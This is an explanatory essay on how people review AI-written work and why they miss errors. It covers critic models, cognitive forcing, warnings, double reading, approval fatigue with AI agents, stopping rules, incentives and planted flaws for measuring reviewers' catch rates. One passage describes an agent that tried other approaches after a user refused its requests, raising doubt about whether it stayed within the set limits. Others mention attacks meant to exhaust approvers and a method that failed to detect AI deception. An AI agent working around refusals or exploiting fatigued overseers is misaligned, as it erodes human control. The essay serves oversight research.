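A critic is an AI that points out faults in another AI's work instead of supplying an answer. In *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, which helps people find errors in AI-written code. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, individual reviewers did better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than CriticGPT alone.

A reviewer who catches no more bugs than the critic could still be useful by rejecting its false objections, as the capsule endoscopy readers did with most of the AI's boxes. But the reviewer would not be an independent safeguard against the bugs the critic misses. In Park and colleagues' experiment, both people and AI models had the most trouble noticing missing steps in an argument. A critic with the same weakness would miss those gaps, and its list of other faults could make the review look complete.

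Shi and colleagues describe later research that tried other ways of dividing the work. Jain and colleagues (2026) found that people relied on an AI more appropriately when it showed them search results and evidence but not its verdict. Debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a human judge, seems to help mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not. Xu and colleagues (2026) split tasks into smaller questions, which helped with facts and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered the conversation's topic, so no one checked whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

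### When help adds catches

If a helper marks a share m of the flaws, it raises the overall catch rate when:

m × gain on marked flaws > (1 − m) × loss on unmarked flaws

The radiologist who relied on the boxes detected 17 percentage points more of the marked lesions but 58 points fewer of the unmarked ones. The boxes therefore had to mark at least 78% of lesions for the radiologist to break even, and they marked 80%. A reviewer who keeps searching unmarked areas as carefully as before doesn't miss more errors there, and so can benefit from a helper that marks a much smaller share of the errors.

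The clearest gains come from AIs that find what people overlook. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, an AI detected 94% of strokes but wrongly flagged half of the scans without one. With its help, readers' sensitivity rose from 75% to 91%, while their specificity fell only from 89% to 84%. They accepted most of the AI's correct marks and rejected many of the false ones, so they became more willing to report a stroke and also better at telling scans with strokes from scans without.

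By contrast, the AI in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* found 74% of aneurysms, fewer than either of the two radiologists it was helping. The junior radiologist found 78% without the AI and 83% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The senior radiologist found 87% both with and without it.

Large gains are also possible in routine screening, where flaws are rare. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes MASAI, a randomised trial in which AI-supported breast screening found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under standard screening. The share of women recalled for further tests did not rise. Radiologists looked at each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks, so they may still have done some of the searching themselves. But the AI also selected which mammograms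 two radiologists would read instead of one, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the marks. Some of the additional cancers were at an early stage and might never have caused harm.

An AI's marks help most with flaws that people can recognise once they look. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, radiologists looking back at missed cancers rated 26% of those missed by people as very visible, compared with 17% of those missed by AI. Marks can draw attention to the cancers that people miss. The cancers that AI misses tend to look less suspicious, so radiologists may find them hard to catch even without the false reassurance of an AI leaving them unmarked.

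The outlook is less favourable when one AI helps people review another's work, because both may make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more closely correlated with each other (0.60) than people's errors were with a model's (0.41). Someone who always picked the right answer when either source had it would score 75% with the two models and 78–79% with people and one model. People working alone therefore had more to add than a second model, but those who saw an AI's answers first lost much of that advantage. If the second AI also accepts the claim that the fare cut brought the new passengers to the bus line, the analyst will have one more reason not to question it.

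## Which changes to the review process help?

An organisation can change how people review AI outputs instead of giving them another AI to help. Each change affects only some steps of a review. For example, asking reviewers to judge for themselves first may help them recognise an error, but it won't help if they never reach the faulty page. Researchers have tested some of these changes on AI outputs. Others come from radiology or forensic science, and a few are only plausible.

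### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who work out their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and may notice an error they would otherwise have missed. Requiring this is one form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms with 199 online participants. For each picture of a meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but chose the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the pictures.

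In the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. In other designs, they saw the suggestion immediately or had no AI. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is estimated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
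| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Pictures the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Pictures the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With forcing, participants followed 48% of wrong suggestions, down from 64%, but they seem to have made less use of right suggestions too, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. They also did much worse than participants without AI on the cases the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

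Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that picks its review tools by popularity might choose badly. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. That difference appeared when participants had to get both the ingredient to remove and its replacement right. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove.

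Radiologists can read an image before looking at the AI's findings. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with a real AI's help. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, while others recorded their own before seeing the AI's and could then revise them. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers when it disagreed. They took no longer, but found the AI less useful.

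The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so agreeing with it more often made them slightly more accurate. In the heart-sound trial, too, answering first did not protect physicians from a failing AI. Answering first therefore seems to make reviewers more independent without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This independence helps if reviewers have knowledge the AI lacks, or if the organisation wants to learn where people and the AI disagree. Fogliato and colleagues also found that radiologists who had answered first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An organisation that has reviewers answer first could automatically send such disagreements to a second person.

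When an AI output is too long for reviewers to write their own version first, such as a 40-page report, they can instead answer questions about how the AI approached the task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had written for five tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

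Participants asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and those asked what would happen if a step changed accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. After adjustment for the tasks and participants' characteristics, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with the assumption questions than with no questions. The paper's conclusion that these questions reduce over-reliance therefore has little support. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful.

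### Hiding the source and other context

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer keeps that answer from influencing the reviewer too early. Other information can be held back for the same reason. Forensic scientists call one such procedure sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner studies and documents the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner learns other details of the case later, and only if the comparison requires them. This order makes it harder for the suspect's print to influence what the examiner sees in an unclear crime-scene print.

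The procedure affects both what people recognise and how much evidence they require. Context probably matters in other fields too. Radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the patients had had cancer, and teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from an AI. But these experiments varied the information people received and did not test a complete procedure for withholding it from reviewers of AI outputs.

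Hiding the source can also lead reviewers to miss errors. Radiologists corrected more errors when they knew whether an AI or a colleague had read a mammogram first. A reviewer who doesn't know that an AI wrote a report may see no reason to check whether its references exist. It therefore seems better to tell reviewers that an AI wrote the report but hide information that is irrelevant to whether the report is right, such as a manager's praise for it. The reviewer can see the original instructions later, when checking whether the report does what was asked. The main drawback is that somebody has to prepare the reviewer's copy and decide what to leave out.

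### Warnings about AI error

A warning takes much less work than either of these changes. It is meant to make reviewers expect more flaws before they begin, so that they search longer or object more readily. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested warnings in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours was more common. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for ten of the 60 pictures, always for the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

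The table shows how often participants were wrong about pictures with that mix of colours.

| | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
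| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, participants who learned that 20% of the suggestions were wrong did better than those who learned nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted pictures. Saying "20% wrong" rather than "80% correct" made no significant difference. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes nearly halved the errors. In the third, the same warning hardly helped while the AI was on.

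Vicente and Matute's third experiment provides only weak evidence for their conclusion that the warning still protected people after the AI was switched off. By then, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The task also made warnings more likely to help. Without the AI, participants got nearly all of these pictures right, so anyone who looked could easily see its errors. A warning helps much less with a subtle flaw, because a reviewer who looks harder may still not know what to look for. The experiments also provide little evidence about the downsides of warnings, since most of the other pictures were so easy that hardly anyone got them wrong, with or without a warning.

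TRR 318, a German research programme, summarises two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

### Short training

Training could teach reviewers things a warning doesn't, such as how a model works and where it tends to fail. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 19 Estonian high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. Another 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles with real ChatGPT answers, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

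| | Training text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Used a wrong answer | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected a right answer | 37% | 19% |

Only the difference in the second row was significant. Overall, students who read the training text made the right choice about 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. In signal detection terms, the averages imply that those who read it had a lower criterion for objecting and a lower d′, at about 0.4 compared with 0.7. With 36 students, these estimates are very rough, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

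The text may also have failed to teach the most relevant lesson. Students who read it spent only about four minutes on it, and they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more so about its limitations. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, including one that told people when to be suspicious by warning them that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data.

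An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial helped people who overestimated their ability but harmed those who underestimated it, so it had no significant effect overall. Reviewers who already doubt their judgement may need evidence that their judgement is good more than another reminder that people make mistakes.

### What Article 14 requires, and whether awareness is enough

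European law also treats awareness of automation bias as part of human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended AI Act, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. All of these duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

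These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. In general, systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An ordinary AI-written report on bus services would probably not count as high-risk.

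The same regulation softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The European Union justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies.

Knowing that an AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough on its own, because reviewers still have to work out which suggestions are wrong. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85% of the warned participants who had the AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its suggestions. On average, they put its error rate at 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. Yet the warned participants were wrong on 32% of the pictures where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even if the 15% who noticed nothing had followed every wrong suggestion, about half of these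 errors must have come from people who said they had noticed mistakes, though some may have noticed them only towards the end.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, as well as be aware of automation bias, but it is hard to show that they do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise automation bias. A company could document a training course much more easily than an improvement in its reviewers' catch rate.

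Awareness may be more useful when it is tied to a specific check. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module based partly on the experiment with Greek teachers, recommends that when an AI criticises a piece of work, the reviewer ask it to quote the passage it objects to and then look for that passage in the original. The idea is sensible, but the module presents no test of it.

### Separate passes, repairs and cheap objections

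Reviewers could also read a document several times, looking for a different kind of flaw each time. This affects both where they look and what they recognise. An analyst might check the figures in the bus brief against the operator's accounts on one pass, and ask what each conclusion leaves out on another. The best evidence for this comes from AI reviewers, which found far more missing steps in an argument when given a description of the possible error types, without raising more false alarms. Nobody has shown that human reviewers would benefit as much.

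Formal checklists, however, did not make radiologists more accurate. Concentrating on one kind of flaw can also make people overlook others, just as surgeons counting instrument movements missed a swab. A reviewer should therefore read the document once without looking for a particular flaw before making any narrower passes. Each extra pass takes time, so it makes sense to reserve them for important flaws that a general reading tends to miss.

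Repairing a flaw and then reviewing again is meant to keep reviewers from stopping after the first flaw they find, however serious it is. The closest evidence comes from laboratory displays in which people missed fewer second targets once the first had disappeared. Unlike removing a target from a display, repairing a document can introduce a new flaw. If an AI corrects the running cost in the bus brief, it may also rewrite the sentence about value for money or leave the old figure in the summary. The second review therefore has to cover the corrected passage and everything that depends on it. The repairs can wait until the end of a pass.

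Reviewers may report fewer doubts when reporting them creates more work. When participants checking emissions figures had to type in the correct value, they rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer right ones. A reviewer who could mark a doubtful sentence with one keystroke might record more small doubts. They would also record more false alarms, which someone would have to resolve. The extra marks are worthwhile if each takes a minute to resolve and a missed flaw would be serious, but not if authors respond to every mark by changing sentences that were correct.

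### A second reviewer who does not know the first verdict

Many breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. Unlike most other changes, double reading can catch a flaw regardless of why the first reader missed it, because the second may look somewhere else, recognise something the first did not, or be more willing to object.

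If the first reviewer catches a share h of the flaws, and the second catches a share r of those the first missed, together they catch:

h + (1 − h) × r

Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of flaws, as the radiologists did in the clinical experiment with added mammograms. If two reviewers miss flaws independently, together they will catch 91%. But the flaws that the first reviewer misses are often harder to see. In the mammography experiment where radiologists saw the first reader's marks, they found only 38% of the cancers that the first reader had missed. At that rate, two reviewers would catch about 81%.

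Hiding the first verdict should help because a second reviewer who sees no objections may assume there is little to find. The mammography experiment did not compare readers who saw the first reader's marks with readers who did not, so it can't show how much difference hiding them makes. It is also unclear how well double reading works for AI-written text. If both reviewers check a claim by searching for the same words, they may find the same misleading page.

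Adding a second reviewer nearly doubles the reviewing time, and settling disagreements takes further time. It also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 5% of sound passages, together they object to nearly 10%. An organisation can limit both problems by using a second reviewer only for the most important parts of a document. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends that people who oversee an AI not benefit from having its output approved. A second reviewer with the same deadline as the first might be as reluctant to object.

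The AI Act requires a second person in one case, when a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by recognising their face at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify the identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's text does not specify whether "separately" means the second person must not know what the first decided.

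### Fewer requests for approval

People who use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as editing files, often have to approve each action. Mitchell and colleagues describe how these users can develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They may then not look for flaws at all.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, which people do because approving each action can mean hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, the request gave too little information for the user to make an informed decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

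These counts don't show how often tired people approve something harmful, because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind has anticipated attacks designed to cause it. A high approval rate is also poor evidence that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that a high rate may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

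Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do on its own, and having people review a complete piece of work instead of every action. They also suggest giving people breaks and rotating them between tasks. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* described a situation where reviewing the whole might have helped. After the participant refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and it was unclear whether the agent was still within the limits the participant had tried to set.

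Removing harmless requests could also reduce the low-prevalence effect, since a larger share of the remaining requests would be harmful. Suppose ten out of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a person reviewing all of them misses 30% of the harmful ones, so three get through. If software automatically approves 900 requests and leaves 100 for the person, the person might miss only 12% of the harmful ones they see. If the software wrongly approves one harmful request, about two get through overall. If it wrongly approves two, about three get through, the same as before, so the change only saves time. These miss rates come from mammography, so the break-even point is only an illustration. But removing harmless requests clearly helps only if the software rarely approves harmful ones, which may be difficult to achieve when the harm is subtle.

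### A protocol for a 40-page report

Suppose the analyst now has to review the full 40-page AI-written report behind the bus brief, with a colleague available for part of a day. The table combines the changes above into one possible procedure.

| Step | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before opening the report, write rough answers to its main questions and list possible explanations for the rise in passengers. | Tested on AI outputs, but only in short tasks. People followed fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. |
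| 2 | Use a copy without the covering note, the AI's statements of confidence or other people's comments. | Borrowed from forensic science. |
| 3 | Read all 40 pages once, marking each doubt with a keystroke and correcting nothing. | Only plausible. The test on figures attributed to an AI showed that requiring corrections made people object less. |
| 4 | Check the important figures and references against their original sources. | Only plausible as a separate pass. |
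| 5 | Go through the reasoning, looking for missing steps and evidence against each main conclusion. | Only plausible for people. A similar instruction helped AI reviewers. |
| 6 | Run software that recalculates sums and tests links. | Only plausible as a way to improve the whole review. |
| 7 | Have the colleague review the conclusions and the pages they depend on, and list any doubts before seeing the analyst's. | Borrowed from mammography. |
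| 8 | Resolve the doubts, repair the flaws, and review the changed passages and everything that depends on them. | Only plausible. |
| 9 | Approve the finished report once, as a whole. | Only plausible. The concern about approval fatigue comes from AI agents. |

The first step gives the analyst a chance to think of the railway closure before reading that the fare cut brought in the new passengers. If they don't think of it then, they may do so while going through the reasoning, or the colleague may bring it up independently. The software comes after the analyst's own reading so that a clean result doesn't make them search less carefully. The software would probably catch the wrong percentage, but not the wrong running cost unless it had access to the operator's accounts.

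If the analyst covers the whole report in each of steps 3 to 5, they will read 120 pages, not counting the sources. When there isn't time for this, they can limit steps 4 and 5 to the claims that would change the decision about the bus line, such as the running cost and the reason for the rise in passengers. A wrong date in the history of the route probably wouldn't change it. If the colleague has only an hour, they should check those same claims, starting from an unmarked copy. Adding a general warning that AI makes mistakes would take almost no effort, but it would not justify leaving out any of these checks.

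## How much checking is enough, and how can an organisation tell whether its reviewers catch flaws?

The protocol for the 40-page report could keep the analyst busy for days, and at some point another minute of checking will no longer be worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that point for a given flaw rate, and how much a reviewer loses by being wrong about the rate.

### When to stop checking

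The calculation uses search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Suppose a draft contains a flaw, and a reviewer who looks steadily would take κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. In the simplest model, the chance that they have found it after V minutes is:

1 − exp(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, the chance is 63% after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after 15, so each extra minute adds less than the one before.

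Let q be the flaw rate, R the minutes needed to repair a flaw the reviewer finds, and c the minutes that a missed flaw costs later. Finding a flaw saves c − R minutes. Checking for another minute is therefore worthwhile until the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered flaw falls to:

q† = κ / (c − R)

Reaching that point takes:

V* = κ × ln(q/q†)

If the flaw rate is below q† to begin with, checking isn't worthwhile at all.

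The model assumes that a draft has at most one flaw that matters, repairs never introduce new flaws, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. The reviewer wants to minimise total expected time, including time other people lose. They decide in advance how long to check, and use all of that time even if they find a flaw early.

Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so the loss from a missed flaw is ten hours and q† is 0.85%. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a flaw. The table compares a reviewer who knows this rate with two whose estimates of it are wrong by a factor of ten.

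| | Believes 1% are flawed | Believes 10% (correct) | Believes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of checking | 0.8 | 12.3 | 23.9 |
| Catch rate | 15% | 92% | 99% |
| Escape rate (drafts that leave review with a flaw) | 8.5% | 0.85% | 0.08% |
| Average minutes of repair | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average minutes lost later | 50.8 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Total minutes per draft | 51.8 | 18.3 | 25.4 |

The trusting reviewer seems to save about 12 minutes per draft, but costs the organisation 33.5 minutes more overall. The suspicious reviewer costs it only seven more. If the true flaw rate is m times the rate the reviewer believes, and both the mistaken reviewer and a well-informed one would do some checking, the loss is:

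κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Lijo concludes that it is better to err on the side of distrust, but the model understates the downside of distrust because it leaves out false alarms. When flaws are rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber the extra flaws a suspicious reviewer catches.

### Better models and lower catch rates

A falling catch rate doesn't prove that reviewers have become complacent. Suppose a better AI model reduces the flaw rate from 10% to 1%. A reviewer who knows this will cut their checking time from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, and their catch rate will fall from 92% to 15%. The share of outputs with a missed flaw will stay at 0.85%, because the reviewer stops checking at the same level of remaining risk.

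In this model, a more accurate AI saves reviewers time but doesn't reduce the number of flaws that get through, unless it is so accurate that nobody needs to check it. Making flaws easier to find saves time and also reduces the number that get through. If links to the exact source passages halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the reviewer in the original example would check for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and the escape rate would halve to 0.42%.

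These results depend on the reviewer being able to find any flaw eventually, which is doubtful for subtle flaws. If the reviewer could recognise only 60% of flaws, however long they looked, they should stop after 9.8 minutes. The escape rate would then be 4.8%, mostly from flaws they could never have found. In this case, a better AI or a more knowledgeable reviewer would reduce the escape rate.

Stopping at the first flaw changes little in this model. A reviewer who does so should search for up to 12.8 minutes if nothing turns up, and the escape rate is 0.77% instead of 0.85%. The difference is small only because the model allows one important flaw per draft, whereas the bus brief has three.

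Lijo also tried two other curves for how the chance of finding a flaw grows with review time. The exact formulas no longer held, but reviewers who trusted the AI too much never took longer or let fewer flaws through.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs on three companies' revenue, profit and operating margin. Lijo had inserted one wrong figure into some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts, and checking everything took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking every line was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

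When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was not the gradual one the model predicts. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. It usually checked nothing at an error rate of 2% and always checked everything at 10% or more.

In another test, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. Reviewers who were told the true rate of 30% caught all 12. When Lijo told them the rate was 3%, they checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine of the wrong figures. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors, based on the time values in the instructions.

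The false 3% rate affected only the reviewers' search for errors. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that showed a figure was wrong, it corrected the figure. Advising reviewers to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, they described it as unverified and then checked nothing, and they missed seven of the 12 wrong figures.

The reviewers were following their instructions, since a full check isn't worthwhile at a 3% error rate. The main lesson for anyone who sets up such a system is that an outdated error rate in the instructions can stop reviewers from checking fully. People are less likely to calculate whether a full check is worthwhile, and they also miss flaws they have looked at.

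### Paying people to stay vigilant

The reviewer in Lijo's model cares about everyone's time. A reviewer who counted only a tenth of the time lost to a missed flaw, 60 minutes instead of 600, would have a q† of 10% and, in the example, wouldn't check at all.

An organisation could try to correct this with bonuses, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this gets more expensive as AI improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, explains that the pay needed to keep reviewers checking rises sharply because they have to work hard on outputs that are almost always correct. A firm might then delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

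Suppose checking an output costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of flaws, and the organisation pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. Checking affects the bonus only when the AI has made a mistake. If 10% of outputs are flawed, checking raises the chance of a bonus by eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to justify the effort. If 1% are flawed, the bonus must be at least $125, and the organisation will pay it on nearly every output.

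Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final work avoids this problem. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit. Random spot checks don't help, because the outputs they sample are nearly always correct.

Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for correcting them. If the organisation plants an error in 5% of outputs and pays $25 for each one the reviewer corrects, checking earns the reviewer $1 per output on average. This justifies the effort whatever the AI's own error rate, and it costs the organisation about $1 per output instead of nearly $125.

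The argument is theoretical and assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, whereas many people also care about their reputation or doing good work. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated workers. Experiments on bonuses have had mixed results. A small bonus had no meaningful effect on people checking emissions figures, but *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a redesigned incentive significantly reduced over-reliance on AI among 180 participants. It also warns that badly designed incentives can make decisions worse.

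### Why counting reported flaws isn't enough

To decide how much checking is enough, an organisation needs to know its flaw rate and how many flaws its reviewers miss. It can't work out either from the number of flaws they report. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with the volume of work. Naito also describes evidence from patent offices that when a promotion left examiners less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. If an office had tracked only the number of applications processed, its figures would have shown an improvement.

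An organisation can look for missed flaws by having an expert recheck a random sample of the outputs that passed, without knowing who reviewed them. Suppose reviewers catch flaws in 60 of 1,000 outputs, and an expert rechecks 200 of the other 940 and finds four flawed. That suggests about 19 flawed outputs got through, so the reviewers caught about 76% of the flawed outputs. If the expert also misses half of the flaws, about 38 got through and the reviewers caught about 61%.

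The same approach can show whether checking is necessary. If experts recheck k outputs and find no flaws, the organisation can be 95% confident that the flaw rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when the flaw rate falls to 0.85%, and showing that the rate is that low would take 352 consecutive clean outputs. If the experts would catch only 80% of flaws, it would take about 440. The result applies only to the same kind of task and the same version of the AI.

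### Planted flaws

An organisation can measure how many flaws its reviewers catch by planting some and counting how many they report. Many airports do this with threat image projection, software that adds recorded images of guns, bombs and knives to X-rays of passengers' bags. It shows security officers threats more often, gives them regular feedback, and measures how many they catch. At many airports, European Union rules require officers who fall below a minimum catch rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

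In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to judge 600 of these images from an airport where the average catch rate was 88%. The officers considered 34% unrealistic. In some, a weapon passed through another object, and in others it lay in plain view where no attacker would leave it. They considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

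Officers probably catch unrealistic threats more easily, so the 88% likely overstates how many real threats they would catch. But even if they caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others. Riz à Porta and colleagues consider the measure good enough for comparing officers, because those who do better on planted threats also do better in certification tests.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's assessments by moving some of its scores at least two points on a five-point scale. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 educational videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed. Participants knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

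Participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the scores that were roughly right. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They caught errors more often when the score was too generous (51%) than when it was too harsh (40%).

In signal detection terms, the pooled results give a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so participants required fairly strong evidence before they objected. With the same skill and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and raised false alarms on 29% of the sound scores. An organisation that planted flaws but didn't count false alarms could not tell whether reviewers who missed the flaws lacked skill or were reluctant to object.

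Participants had already scored the videos themselves, and they changed their score in only 21% of the cases with a planted error. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people often recognise a problem without acting on it, but keeping their own score was often the right response to a bad AI score. A workplace test should count a flaw as caught only if the reviewer reports or corrects it.

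The 44% may be too high for subtle flaws in general. The researchers excluded planted errors that people could recognise only with outside knowledge, and these may be the hardest to catch. In one video about cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI detected the error, but all 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they did not know enough to judge.

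### How many planted flaws are enough?

Suppose an organisation plants 50 flaws and its reviewers catch 22, also 44%. The true catch rate could be considerably higher or lower. If h is the observed catch rate and n the number of planted flaws, a standard formula for the 95% interval is:

[h + z²/2n ± z × √(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here the interval runs from 31% to 58%. With 200 planted flaws and 88 caught, it would run from 37% to 51%. If the organisation introduced a new procedure and reviewers caught 30 of another 50, the rise from 44% to 60% could be due to chance.

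The formula assumes that each flaw is a separate test. Showing the same ten flaws to five reviewers also gives 50 results, but they are much weaker evidence of how reviewers would do on other flaws. Dong and colleagues collected 312 judgements of planted errors, but these covered only 26 different errors in 12 videos.

The choice of flaws matters as much as their number. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, some of the wrong figures came from another company in the same brief, so the same number appeared twice. The reviewer caught 89% of these, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. For a realistic test, an organisation can reuse errors its AI made that somebody later corrected. Yin and colleagues recommend this because nothing about such errors reveals that they are part of a test. However, this method includes only flaws that somebody once noticed.

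### Estimating missed flaws from two reviewers

If two reviewers check the same document separately and the organisation records which flaws each finds, it can also estimate how many they both missed, without planting any flaws. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by tagging and releasing some fish and later checking what share of a second catch has tags.

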